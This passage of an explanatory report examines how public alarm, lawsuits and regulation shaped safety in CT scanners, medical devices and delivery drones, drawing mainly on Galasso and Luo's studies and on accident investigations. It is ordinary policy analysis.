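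This method works only if safety patenting would have followed the same trend as other patenting without the scare. The gap between them was roughly constant before the scare, which supports that assumption. After 2010 the gap widened each year, and it became statistically significant in 2013. A slow rise fits with research that takes years, but other influences could also have widened the gap over that time.

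Most of the patents came from firms working on both safety and other features. If a firm funded safety research by cutting its work on image quality, the comparison group would shrink and the estimate would be too high. Galasso and Luo therefore tried comparisons with technology that the scare was less likely to affect.

| Comparison group | Estimated rise in safety patents |
|---|---|
| Other features of radiation diagnostic devices | About 110% |
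| MRI, ultrasound and similar devices, or medical implants | 56% to 87% |
| Medical implants, leaving out every firm that patents in both fields | 36% |

The 36% estimate comes from a very strict test that excludes 56% of the safety patents, including those of large manufacturers with the most to gain from safer scanners. It is also less statistically certain than the main result. Safety patenting probably rose substantially, but perhaps by less than the headline figure.

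### New products, fewer scans and newer scanners

Not every patent becomes a product, so Galasso and Luo also examined the applications that manufacturers must submit to the FDA before selling a device. From 2010 to 2017, applications for radiation diagnostic devices rose by about 30% relative to those for other moderate-risk devices. Nearly all the increase came from applications whose summaries mentioned "dose". Applications that did not mention it did not rise significantly, so a general boom in scanner development is an unlikely explanation.

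To see whether buyers had changed their behaviour, Galasso and Luo examined records from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They found that high-radiation scans fell by about 20% after 2010 relative to MRI, ultrasound and low-dose X-rays.

That figure is probably too high. In 2011, Medicare introduced a single billing code for scanning the abdomen and pelvis together, which doctors had previously billed as two scans. *ED CT of the Abdomen and Pelvis Utilization has Continued to Increase* (Selvarajan, Levin and colleagues, 2014) found that the recorded number of these scans outside emergency departments fell from 7.7 million in 2010 to 4.2 million in 2011. When each combined scan was counted as two, as before, the number was stable at 7.8 million outside emergency departments and rose within them. Galasso and Luo used only codes that existed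 throughout 2005–2017, which would leave out the new code and make many of these scans seem to disappear.

Some of the decline seems to have been real. After years of rapid growth, the number of CT scans among Medicare patients fell by 1.7% in 2010, before the billing codes changed, according to Health Imaging's *CT growth comes to a halt, except in the ED*. High-radiation scans also fell by roughly a further 10% in California and Alabama, the states with the six hospitals that the FDA investigated. A national billing change would not easily explain that difference.

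Hospitals and clinics also became about 25% more likely to replace or substantially upgrade a CT scanner, relative to chest X-ray equipment. The increase was much larger at the six hospitals under investigation. Falling prices do not seem to explain the overall increase, since the one estimate Galasso and Luo could find showed CT prices rising. Buyers were getting more new scanners while doing fewer scans, which suggests that they wanted safer machines.

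The scare cost the manufacturers less than one might expect. GE's shares fell on the news, but those of the other leading scanner makers did not. The largest companies increased their share of the US market between 2011 and 2013. Galasso and Luo suggest that manufacturers overall may have benefited from demand for newer, safer machines. Much of the pressure to make scanners safer therefore came from the chance to win sales, and relatively little from customers punishing the firms whose scanners were involved in the overdoses.

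### Dose alerts and a method from the 1970s

Manufacturers made scanners safer partly by adding features to prevent mistakes: screens that displayed the dose, alerts when it passed a chosen limit, software that recorded it, and better instructions for particular scans. Cedars-Sinai's chief executive had asked for several of these immediately after the overdoses became public. The features required little new research, and in October 2010 the manufacturers' trade association, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), published a standard for dose checks.

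Manufacturers also changed how scanners turn X-ray measurements into pictures. For more than 30 years, most scanners had used filtered back projection, a fast calculation that needs a high dose to produce a clear image. Iterative reconstruction instead starts with a guess at what the body looks like, then repeatedly compares it with the measurements and improves it. This method can produce a usable image from much noisier measurements, which allows dose cuts of up to 90%.

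Iterative reconstruction dates from the 1970s, but manufacturers had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes per image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. Even with modern computers it was slower at first, and the smoother images looked artificial to radiologists, who by one estimate needed about 90 days to get used to them. Hospitals also had to pay for the software. John Boone, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, said in Radiology Business' *Penalties Loom for a Third of Outpatient CT Installed Base* that his institution had paid $70,000 per scanner, even after a large discount.

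After 2010, 52% of the new CT systems submitted to the FDA offered iterative reconstruction. Of the 66 CT applications that included it, 38 mentioned reducing the dose, compared with none of the 118 that didn't include it. GE and Siemens had it in new products in 2010 and Toshiba and Philips in 2011, while Hitachi, the smallest of the five leading manufacturers, took until 2015. In the published version of their study, Galasso and Luo report that smaller firms increased their safety patenting about as much as large ones, but that large firms brought safer products to market faster.

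GE and Siemens moved so fast that they must have done some of the work before the scare. An industry insider told Galasso and Luo that manufacturers had always tried to limit radiation, but doctors had mainly wanted to "see more stuff". The scare seems to have made hospitals willing to pay for an existing technology despite its drawbacks. Hospitals then advertised it to patients, and the head of radiology at one Minnesota imaging centre called the lower dose "a real selling point".

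### What regulators and lawsuits contributed

Formal regulation changed little at first. The FDA had found no violations, and a bill to require certification for people who operate the machines had 134 co-sponsors but never passed Congress. *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, a Brookings article by Galasso and Luo, adds that courts cleared the manufacturers of liability because the hospitals had caused most of the errors.

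But the FDA did respond. From late 2009, its approval times for radiation diagnostic devices rose relative to those for other devices, which suggests that it was examining radiation devices more closely. In November 2010 it wrote to the industry to ask for better instructions, and it was working with manufacturers on software to block accidental overdoses. MITA's director, Gail Rodriguez, later said of the agency's campaign against unnecessary radiation, "They are driving us hard".

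Regulators therefore deserve some of the credit for the alerts and dose displays. Galasso and Luo reply that the FDA was mostly repeating what users had already requested, but a company has more reason to act on a request when it comes from the regulator that approves its products. Their argument is more convincing for iterative reconstruction, which went well beyond the industry's standards and anything the FDA or medical societies had requested.

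Fear of lawsuits is harder to separate from fear of radiation. In Galasso and Luo's model, a hospital worries about harm to its patients and malpractice claims after an overdose, so it could buy a safer scanner for either reason or both. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) acknowledges that the profit from features such as dose alerts depends strongly on regulation and liability, including whether the features become mandatory and how large the damages are. The patent comparison captures everything that changed for radiation safety after 2009, so it cannot show how much manufacturers would have done if hospitals had been immune from lawsuits.

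In 2014, Congress tied Medicare payments to whether CT scanners met XR-29, a standard that the industry had published the year before. The standard requires automatic dose adjustment, ready-made settings for common scans, electronic dose records, and alerts. *Payment Reduction for Computed Tomography (CT) Diagnostic Imaging Services*, a notice from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, set the penalty for using a scanner without these features at 5% of the equipment part of the fee in 2016 and 15% from 2017. CMS's *Computed Tomography Modifier Reduction List* shows that the 15% cut still applied in 2026.

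The law addressed a problem the market had not solved. As hospitals prepared for the penalty, MITA estimated that about a third of scanners used for outpatients would need replacing. Most of the others needed a software update, and only about 27% of all the scanners already met the standard. Imaging Technology News (2015) reported that 36% of imaging managers surveyed in August 2015 said they would not comply in time. Nearly six years after the scare, many patients were still being scanned on machines without basic protections that manufacturers had been selling for years.

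The penalty makes Galasso and Luo's evidence on upgrades harder to interpret, because their figures run to 2018 and include hospitals that replaced scanners to avoid it. The penalty cannot explain the rise in safety patents by 2013. Manufacturers stood to gain from a rule that made old scanners less profitable to run, and their trade association helped bring it about. Public alarm may have done more than regulation to get safer scanners designed, while regulation may have done more to get old ones replaced.

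### Did patients receive less radiation?

Galasso and Luo measured innovation and buying, which are signs of better safety practice. Showing that patients were safer would require evidence that they received less radiation and, ideally, that fewer became ill.

Mettler, Mahesh and colleagues estimated in *Patient exposure from radiologic and nuclear medicine procedures in the United States* that the average American's yearly dose from medical procedures fell from 2.9 millisieverts in 2006 to 2.3 in 2016, a drop of about 20%. (A millisievert measures dose weighted by its likely effect on the body.) Much of the drop came from a decline in nuclear medicine tests, in which patients receive a radioactive substance, rather than from CT. Doctors were using fewer of these tests partly because Medicare had cut what it paid for them.

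The average American's dose from CT alone fell by only 6%. But the number of scans had grown by 25%, from 67 million to 84 million, while the population had grown by about 8%, so the average dose per scan must have fallen by roughly a fifth. The additional scans offset that reduction, and the country's total dose from CT did not fall.

These estimates can't show with any confidence that the scare caused even the fall in dose per scan, because they compare only two years, and the first is three years before the overdoses became public. Mahadevappa Mahesh, one of the researchers, credited equipment that adjusts the dose automatically, more efficient detectors, campaigns by medical societies and accreditation requirements. In Switzerland, the average dose per CT scan also fell, by 17% between 2013 and 2018, according to *Annual Exposure of the Swiss Population from Medical Imaging in 2018*.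 Doses may therefore have fallen without the American scare, but the same manufacturers sell scanners around the world, so the scare could also have made Swiss scanners safer.

More recent evidence supports the link between new machines and lower doses. Weaver, Ataei and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional CT dose reduction*, analysed 695,575 scans at a Chicago hospital system between 2015 and 2024. After adjusting for patients' age and weight, they found that radiation output per scan fell for all ten of the most common scan types, by up to 5% a year. The newest scanners generally had the lowest output, and in tests they showed faint objects better than older machines using more radiation. Staff also changed their technique, for instance by scanning the same area fewer times.

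Hospitals still choose the settings, so a better machine does not guarantee a low dose. Siddique, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging longitudinal ACR CT Dose Index Registry data to improve interpretation*, compared a Kentucky hospital with others in a national registry. Its typical dose for one kind of neck scan exceeded that of 75% of the other hospitals in 19 of the 21 quarters studied, and its doses across common scans rose in 2025. *Large variation in radiation dose for routine abdomen CT* found that big differences in dose persisted and that little was known about how often hospitals used the available dose-saving features.

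Fear also did not hold down the number of scans for long. Americans had 93 million in 2023. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2025) projected that these would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers. The projection rests largely on studies of atomic bomb survivors and assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses. *CT scanning and questions about benefit versus risk* (McCollough and Millman, 2025) criticised media coverage of the projection as alarmist and stressed that CT reduces deaths by improving diagnosis. Fear makes patients less safe if it leads them to refuse a scan that would have found a tumour. None of these studies counts accidental overdoses like those at Cedars-Sinai, so it remains unknown whether the new alerts made them rarer.

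### Why hospitals could reward safer scanners

Hospitals were unusually well equipped to judge scanners because they employ radiologists and physicists and buy repeatedly from a handful of companies. Galasso and Luo argue in their Brookings article that market forces work well when a risk is clear and buyers can make informed choices, and that regulation and liability matter more when those conditions are missing. The people at risk were also the hospitals' own patients, who could ask about radiation or go elsewhere.

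Radiation dose is also easy to measure. A scanner can report it for every patient, so a hospital can compare two machines without waiting for injuries. The FDA quickly concluded that the manufacturers had broken no rules, so they avoided the disruption that recalls had caused other device makers and could keep their engineers working on new products.

Above all, much safer scanners were already possible. Galasso and Luo's model shows why this matters. It gives each scanner a quality score, b, for features such as speed and sharpness, and a risk score, r, both between 0 and 1. The scanner's value to a hospital is

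value = b − r × H

where H is how costly the hospital expects overexposure to be. A scare raises H. Suppose the current scanner has a quality of 0.6 and a risk of 0.8, and a new one has a quality of 0.5 and a risk of 0.4. When H is 0.2, the current scanner is worth 0.44 and the new one 0.42, so the hospital keeps what it has. If a scare doubles H to 0.4, the values fall to 0.28 and 0.34, and the hospital prefers the safer machine even though its pictures are worse.

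The same scare can discourage innovation if the current product is already safe. Suppose a new design is equally likely to have any combination of quality and risk. With the risky scanner above, doubling H raises the share of designs that a hospital would prefer to its current machine from 46% to 52%. If the current scanner had a risk of only 0.2, that share would fall from 34% to 28%, because most new designs would be riskier. The effect reverses at a current risk of 0.5, but that exact value depends on the assumption that all combinations are equally likely.

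## Lawsuits over medical devices, 1990 to 2024

Courts cleared the makers of CT scanners, but makers of other medical devices faced far more litigation. Between 1995 and 2020, patients filed more than 215,000 federal claims against 16 leading device companies. Later devices seem to have been safer, although companies released new products more slowly while the cases lasted. But when patients sued a chemical company that had only supplied material for a jaw implant, several large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Patents on new implants fell by about a third.

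### When lawsuits work better than rules

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation.

| Consideration | Lawsuits work better when | Rules work better when |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows about the risk | Firms and victims know more than officials | Officials know more, or must go looking for the harm |
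| Whether the firm can pay | Its assets cover the harm it could cause | It would go bankrupt first |
| Whether it can escape a lawsuit | Victims can tell who hurt them | The harm is hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents, and so court cases, are rare | Litigation costs more than inspection |

A company with assets of 10 million that could cause 100 million in harm can lose only the 10 million, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make it take enough precautions. A regulator can require those precautions in advance, however little the company owns.

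Courts can partly make up for lawsuits that never happen by awarding higher damages in those that do. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that if a firm pays for only a fraction q of the harm h that it causes, damages should be h ÷ q. A firm that pays for one injury in four should pay four times the harm each time. This does not help if the firm cannot afford the damages, or if each injury is too small to justify the cost of suing. Several American estimates put the legal and other costs of lawsuits at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

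Liability suits medical devices in some ways, because the manufacturer usually knows its design better than the FDA does and a patient can often find out who made a failed implant. Regulation is also useful, because small manufacturers can go bankrupt and patients cannot easily judge a device before a surgeon implants it. Shavell concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that using both is generally best, because neither is reliable alone.

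### Do customers make lawsuits unnecessary?

Polinsky and Shavell doubt the value of liability to customers for widely sold products because fear of losing sales and pressure from regulators already make these products safer. Sales of Guidant's defibrillators, for example, fell by 19% after its recalls. Car makers began fitting electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, before American rules required it. Any safety benefit from lawsuits is only the improvement beyond what these other pressures produce.

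Polinsky and Shavell rely mainly on several studies that found no measurable safety benefit from liability. Makers of small aircraft spent about nine times as much on liability and legal defence in the 1980s as in the 1970s, but researchers could not link any fall in fatal accidents to the increase. Polinsky and Shavell accept that lawsuits can help when customers and regulators both overlook a precaution, such as a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones.

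Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that this comparison was lopsided because it required statistical proof that lawsuits work but relied on a handful of examples to show that markets do. The studies of liability were few and used crude data, so their failure to find a benefit was weak evidence that none existed. Small aircraft were also a poor test, because a manufacturer has to keep its planes from crashing to have a usable product.

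Other research suggested that liability did encourage safer design. A 1991 study of cars concluded that liability had contributed to most of the safety improvements examined and had sometimes brought them about sooner. In a 1983 study, interviews with executives at large firms suggested that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although the firms were often unsure what the courts wanted.

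Goldberg and Zipursky also point out that customers react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. Polinsky and Shavell cite the same recall as an example of market discipline, because Firestone's worldwide sales immediately fell by half. A firm that foresaw such a loss would have good reason to act earlier, so a reaction that came too late for the people who died can still deter other firms.

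Their most important objection is that publicity, regulation and lawsuits reinforce one another. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a lawsuit can expose a hidden danger, but news of injuries can also prompt lawsuits and new rules. If so, abolishing liability would also weaken the market forces and regulation that Polinsky and Shavell rely on to replace it. Neither side had data to show how strong these links were.

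### What device makers did during lawsuits

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Galasso and Luo looked at multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of similar claims from around the country. They found 37 of these large groups of claims against the companies, and nearly all involved a settlement.

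The study recorded whether each company applied to the FDA each year to sell a new product in a given narrow category, such as one type of hip implant. It then used difference-in-differences, with categories that had no lawsuits as the comparison group.

In the categories that patients sued over at some point, the companies had a 37% chance of submitting a new product in a year without active lawsuits. Lawsuits lowered that chance by roughly 15 percentage points, or about 40%. The typical case lasted around seven years. Competitors in the same category also slowed down, by about half as much.

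The slowdown did not spread to the defendants' other products, even closely related ones. The defendants submitted more new products in some other categories within the same branch of medicine, which suggests they moved staff and money there. They also kept patenting at least as much as before. The rate of new products returned to its earlier level by about the second year after the lawsuits ended.

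New products stayed scarce until the lawsuits ended, however long the cases lasted, so the companies seem to have been waiting for them to finish. If the companies had only needed time to design something safer, new products should have reappeared during the longer cases. One likely reason for the delay is that patients' lawyers can use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. The threat of damages gives firms a reason to make safer products, but they may delay selling them while a lawsuit is active.

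The slowdown itself is more certain than its size. When Galasso and Luo allowed for changes over time within each firm's narrowest areas of technology, their estimate of the slowdown fell by about half and was only weakly statistically significant.

### Did the devices become safer?

Galasso and Luo had no data on how much hospitals used each device, so they could not calculate injury rates. They relied instead on the reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths that manufacturers, hospitals and others send to the FDA. For the devices that each firm introduced in a given year, they counted all later reports and the serious ones, meaning injuries and deaths. They also calculated

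serious share = (injuries + deaths) ÷ (malfunctions + injuries + deaths)

All three measures were lower for devices introduced during lawsuits than for earlier devices, and lower still for those introduced afterwards.

Looking at total reports, serious reports and the serious share together helps to rule out some other explanations for the improvement. Suppose a device has 100 reports, 40 of them serious. If doctors used it half as often, there might be 50 reports, 20 of them serious, but the serious share would still be 40%. If the manufacturer started reporting more minor faults, the serious share would fall but the total would rise. Neither change alone would lower all three measures. Both together could, as could doctors choosing other treatments for their sickest patients, so the improvement is probable but not certain.

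For separate evidence, Galasso and Luo searched patent titles and summaries for words such as "safe", "error" and "failure". During lawsuits, firms were more likely to patent safety technology, and it made up a larger share of their patents. Both measures returned to normal when the lawsuits ended, but the newest devices continued to have better safety records. Firms may have used research done during the lawsuits in products they launched later.

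Damages may not be the only reason firms improved their products. Doctors and patients also learn about a device's possible dangers from a major lawsuit, so a firm may improve its products to win back customers as well as to avoid paying more claims. The study measures the combined effect of liability and any drop in demand that came with it.

Lawsuits could also discourage some safer products. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts may be harsher on unfamiliar risks than on familiar ones. A firm might then decide not to introduce a device that would cause fewer injuries overall, because some of those injuries would be of an unfamiliar kind. Galasso and Luo could only measure the safety of devices that firms introduced.

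### Hidden injury reports

Dangerous products attract lawsuits, but they may also give firms other reasons to delay new products. To separate the effect of lawsuits from those other reasons, researchers look for a natural experiment, an outside event that makes lawsuits more or less likely without changing the products. A little-known FDA reporting programme came close to providing one.

By the 1990s, about 15 FDA employees were reviewing thousands of reports of injuries and malfunctions each month. To reduce the work, the agency let manufacturers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead of a separate report for each event. The programme began in 1999 with 12 product categories and grew to about 100.

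The FDA normally puts these reports in a public database, but it left the summaries out and later said their format was incompatible. By 2019 the hidden collection contained 5.8 million reports, 39% of them involving injuries or deaths. The public database received 8.2 million over the same period. A former head of the FDA said he had not known about the programme. The agency ended it in June 2019, three months after Kaiser Health News revealed it.

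The programme let Galasso and Luo compare public reports, which lawyers could find, with hidden ones. An extra 1,000 public reports about a firm's devices in a category in one year was associated with a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of active lawsuits, as large as the average chance across the sample. An extra 1,000 hidden reports made no difference.

Lawyers search the public database for potential cases and clients, which would explain the result. The hidden reports may have described events that were less likely to lead to lawsuits anyway, because manufacturers had some choice over which events to put in the summaries, and FDA rules excluded deaths and some serious injuries from them. But the pattern remained when Galasso and Luo left out the original 12 categories, whose problems were already well known.

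This supports Goldberg and Zipursky's view that lawsuits depend on publicity and regulation. An FDA administrative decision seems to have protected some manufacturers from lawsuits, but it did not make their devices safer. Hospitals could not see the hidden reports either, so they had less information when choosing what to buy. Galasso and Luo did not study hospitals' purchases. European regulators also collected reports of device injuries and, as of 2018, refused to publish them.

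### Riegel v. Medtronic

The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* provided a second natural experiment. The FDA requires clinical evidence for the riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators, through a process called premarket approval. The court ruled that patients could not use state liability law to challenge aspects of these devices that the FDA had reviewed, which usually include the design. Devices that reached the market through the easier 510(k) route did not get this protection.

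Supporters of such protection argue that FDA experts can weigh a device's benefits for all patients against its risks, while a jury sees one injured patient. After the ruling, the chance of active lawsuits over devices with premarket approval fell about three percentage points relative to high-risk 510(k) devices. Some lawyers got around the ruling by claiming a device had been badly made rather than badly designed.

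Before 2008, lawsuits over devices with premarket approval lowered the chance of a new product by 12 percentage points. Afterwards they had no noticeable effect, perhaps because a firm accused of a manufacturing error has less reason to hold back a new design.

Galasso and Luo also used the hidden reports and the *Riegel* ruling to re-estimate how much lawsuits slow new products. All three estimates pointed to a slowdown, but each implied that the chance of a new product fell by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. They support the direction of the main result but give little information about its size.

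*Riegel* could also help settle the dispute over whether liability adds anything to regulation and market forces. The ruling weakened liability for one group of devices, while the FDA continued to regulate them and hospitals could still refuse to buy them. If liability had been making these devices safer, they should have become less safe relative to 510(k) devices after the ruling. Galasso and Luo used the ruling to study lawsuits and new products, but did not compare the safety of the two groups.

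### When lawsuits drove suppliers away

Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the jaw joint in the 1980s. Surgeons liked its product at first, but some of the implants broke apart and patients lost bone. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons, who were to stop using the implants, and in June the company filed for bankruptcy. Patients could expect little money from Vitek, so they sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants.

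*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes the lawsuits against DuPont over implants that contained its material. Each implant contained about five cents' worth, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from these sales. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

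Lawsuits over silicone breast implants put other suppliers at risk around the same time. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Leaving the market meant losing little revenue, since sales of polymers for implants equaled only 0.005% of their sales to other industries.

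Patenting of implants then fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. This figure excludes jaw and breast implants, which had caused the original lawsuits, and so shows the decline in other implants, such as heart valves and replacement joints. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. A general loss of interest in implants is therefore a less likely explanation. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from having fewer faulty implants.

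A supplier can raise its price to cover its legal costs, but only up to a point. Suppose the most that implant makers would pay for the material in one device is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the material costs almost nothing to produce. Without lawsuits, the supplier earns the most by charging $50, and half the implant makers buy. If each sale adds an expected legal cost of $40, the most profitable price is $70, and only 30% buy. Once the expected legal cost reaches $100, the supplier can't make a profit at any price and leaves the market.

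Differences in profit and control over design help explain why the two kinds of lawsuit had such different effects. The 16 device makers profited from the products that patients sued over, so they had a reason to stay in the market, and they could redesign those products. DuPont did not design the jaw implants, and its legal costs were thousands of times what it had earned from them. Its most reliable way to avoid more lawsuits was to stop selling the material used in them.

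Congress addressed the problem in 1998 by exempting suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patients could still sue the manufacturers. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later, but Galasso and Luo did not establish how much of the recovery the law caused.

They suggest that AI and robotics could face a similar problem, because large suppliers may avoid start-ups whose products cause unpredictable harm that the start-ups could not pay for. But a company that supplies an AI model to such start-ups may have more control over the danger than DuPont had, since it can change the model. Liability could then give the company a reason to make the model safer instead of withdrawing it, if the business is profitable enough.

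## Drone crashes and voluntary safeguards, 2015 to 2026

The lawsuits over medical devices began with injured patients, but the drone crashes that led DJI, Matternet and Amazon to change their products or pause their flights injured nobody, so the pressure came from a president, a postal service and aviation regulators. Companies made repairs quickly when a customer or a regulator could ground the drones. One manufacturer kept a voluntary safeguard for ten years before removing it.

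### DJI's no-fly zones

Early on 26 January 2015, a small four-rotor drone crashed on the White House grounds. According to MPR News' *No charges for operator of drone that crashed at White House* (2015), a man had borrowed it from a friend and was flying it in and around his apartment in downtown Washington. It climbed to about 100 feet and headed west, and he could not regain control. He went to sleep without knowing where it had gone, saw the news when he woke up, and reported himself.

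The next day President Obama called for drone regulation (Geier, 2015, *Obama calls for drone regulation after White House crash*). A day later DJI, the drone's Chinese manufacturer, announced a software update to stop its Phantom drones from flying within 25 km of the capital (*Chinese company limits US drone use after White House crash*, 2015). The public call for change came from the government, and DJI's customers had little reason to ask for an update that limited what they could do with their drones.

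The update used geofencing, in which the drone finds its position by GPS and compares it with a map of no-fly zones. The app warns the pilot near a restricted area, and the drone will not fly into it. DJI had introduced the system around airports in 2013. In November 2015, Fortune (2015) reported that DJI was about to release a "mandatory" update in the United States and Europe, and was working to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events. A drone had crashed into the stands during a match at that year's US Open tennis tournament.

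The man's apartment was well inside the 25 km zone, so the block might have prevented the White House flight, provided the drone could pick up a GPS signal there. The number of other flights that geofencing prevented is harder to estimate, because accident reports don't cover flights that never happened.

DJI itself made the update mandatory for its customers. American rules required only a warning, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing the block in the United States with a warning that pilots can dismiss, as it had already done in Britain and several other European countries.

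DJI (2025) explained that formal rules had been sparse when it introduced geofencing, but that regulators had since mapped restricted areas and begun enforcing the rules. It also argued that responsibility for a flight ultimately lies with the operator, and that remote identification makes enforcement easier. The US rule on remote identification requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026). (The Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, regulates American airspace.)

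Critics doubted that warnings would be enough. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) pointed out that a DJI drone flying without permission had just collided with a firefighting aircraft. Engadget added that the drone may not have been broadcasting its identity, which left the FBI to find the pilot by other means. One collision cannot show that removing the block made flying more dangerous, but it exposes a gap in DJI's argument. Remote identification helps the police find a pilot after a violation, whereas geofencing could stop the flight from happening. A warning helps a pilot who doesn't know about a restriction, but it doesn't stop one who ignores it or has lost control, like the man in 2015.

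DJI's case is stronger for pilots who have official permission to fly in a restricted area, since a block can interfere with their authorized flights. The company also replaced its own map with the FAA's, so the warnings should match the law more closely.

Politics may also have played a part. The Tom's Guide article *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas* noted that hostility to China had been growing in the US government. DJI did not give this as a reason. Much of the hostility concerned national security rather than crashes, so keeping the block would probably have gained DJI little support in Washington.

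DJI kept its voluntary flight block for ten years, long after the White House crash had left the news. But because no rule required the block, DJI could remove it without first convincing a regulator that warnings would work as well.

### Matternet's parachutes

Swiss Post hired the American company Matternet to fly medical samples between hospitals and laboratories. The drones made more than 3,000 deliveries in Zurich, Berne and Lugano before Swiss Post suspended the service for a second time in May 2019, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Technical improvements required to resume Swiss Post drone healthcare deliveries*.

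The first suspension followed an emergency landing on Lake Zurich that January. IPC (2019) reported that a short circuit had probably cut the power to the GPS. The drone stopped its rotors and came down by parachute, as designed. Flights resumed in April with a backup power circuit.

On 9 May the parachute failed. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390* (2023) traces the crash to a combination of faults. The drone had three sensors for measuring its movement, but the software could use only two of them to control the flight. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is wrong, whereas with three it can reject the reading that differs from the other two.

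About a minute into the flight, the drone began to shake violently. Investigators could not determine the cause, but thought a bird strike or a damaged propeller was most likely. The two sensors' readings diverged until, 22 seconds later, the drone stopped its motors and released its parachute. A sharp metal edge cut the parachute's rope, and the drone fell about 100 metres into a wood, landing some 50 metres from a group of children and two kindergarten teachers. None of them heard its warning signal.

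Newer software could compare all three sensors, but the flight controller's manufacturer had recommended that setting only a week before the crash, in an online forum. Matternet said the recommendation did not apply to its controller, which it had bought in late 2018. The parachute rope was a more obvious oversight, because an international standard published eight months before the crash required that sharp edges not cut or damage a drone's parachute ropes.

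Swiss Post asked Matternet to reinforce the ropes with metal braiding, add a second one and make the warning easier to hear, according to ARPAS-UK. In an interim report that June, the investigators recommended a stronger parachute system and a louder warning. Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) required Matternet to meet the parachute standard, inspect the system regularly and reduce the drone's top speed by 20%. In their final report, the investigators then identified weaknesses that Swiss Post's requests had not covered.

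| Weakness | Who called for a change | What Matternet reported changing |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp edge could cut the parachute rope | Swiss Post, investigators, FOCA | Removed sharp edges, added steel sheathing and a second rope |
| People nearby could not hear the warning | Swiss Post, investigators | Fitted a louder, continuous siren |
| Software could not identify a faulty sensor | Investigators | Switched to two sensors shielded from vibration, with the third as a backup |
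| The drone could cause serious injury even under a working parachute | Investigators | Nothing specific |
| Losing one motor would bring the drone down | Investigators | Nothing specific |

The fourth weakness follows from the drone's weight and speed. The energy of an impact is

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A fully loaded drone weighed 13.2 kg and could descend under its parachute at 5 metres per second, giving an impact energy of ½ × 13.2 × 5² = 165 joules. Many regulations use 80 joules as the threshold for fatal injuries, and an American rule from 2021 set a limit of about 34 joules even for restricted flights over people. Preventing the rope from snapping did not reduce the energy of a landing under the parachute. FOCA later listed the recommendation on impact energy as implemented, but Matternet's list of changes, which it described as incomplete, does not mention a lighter drone or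 a slower descent.

The investigators recommended a design with backup motors to reduce the danger from motor failure. They assumed that each motor would fail once every 1,600 hours on average, so a drone with four motors would lose one and come down about once every 400 hours. By their simplified estimate, a drone with six motors would fail completely about once every 85,000 hours.

Swiss Post got a much quicker response than the hospitals that used the Therac-25. Three months after the Zurich crash, Matternet was already working on the changes Swiss Post wanted, according to Aviation Today (2019). Swiss Post put commercial pressure on Matternet by suspending the service. But FOCA wanted the same parachute repairs and could have kept the drones grounded, so it is unclear what Swiss Post would have achieved alone. Swiss Post's requests dealt with the parts that had visibly failed, and it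 took an official investigation to find the less obvious weaknesses.

FOCA eventually let the Zurich flights resume after an independent check of the parachute system. The repairs clearly improved safety practice, but their effect on accidents would take much longer to measure. Matternet had had two incidents in 3,000 deliveries, or about one in 1,500. At that rate, it would have about a 37% chance of making its next 1,500 deliveries without an incident even if the repairs had achieved nothing. For a run of about 4,500 deliveries, the chance would be 5%.

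### Amazon's crashes and pauses

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs about 80 pounds (36 kg), roughly three times as much as Matternet's. According to FLYING's *Amazon Temporarily Pauses Drone Delivery Service*, MK30s crashed at the company's Oregon test site in September and December 2024, and some of the crashes reportedly involved a software problem in light rain. On 17 January 2025, Amazon paused deliveries in Texas and Arizona to change the software.

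Amazon played down the connection. A spokesman told GeekWire (2025) that the December crash was "not the primary reason" for the pause. By April, when deliveries resumed, the company was calling the pause "unrelated to any test incidents" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Only the first statement leaves open the possibility that the crash was a secondary reason. Amazon hopes to fly drones over people's homes, so it has a motive for keeping crashes out of the explanation. But it also described its test crashes as part of a strategy of pushing the drone hard in controlled conditions, and it is better to find faults at a test site than over a neighbourhood.

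The pause was voluntary, like Uber's halt to testing after its 2018 crash, but Amazon said it would resume deliveries only when the FAA had approved the changes. The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, were also looking into the test crashes. Regulators therefore had more obvious influence over the changes than customers did.

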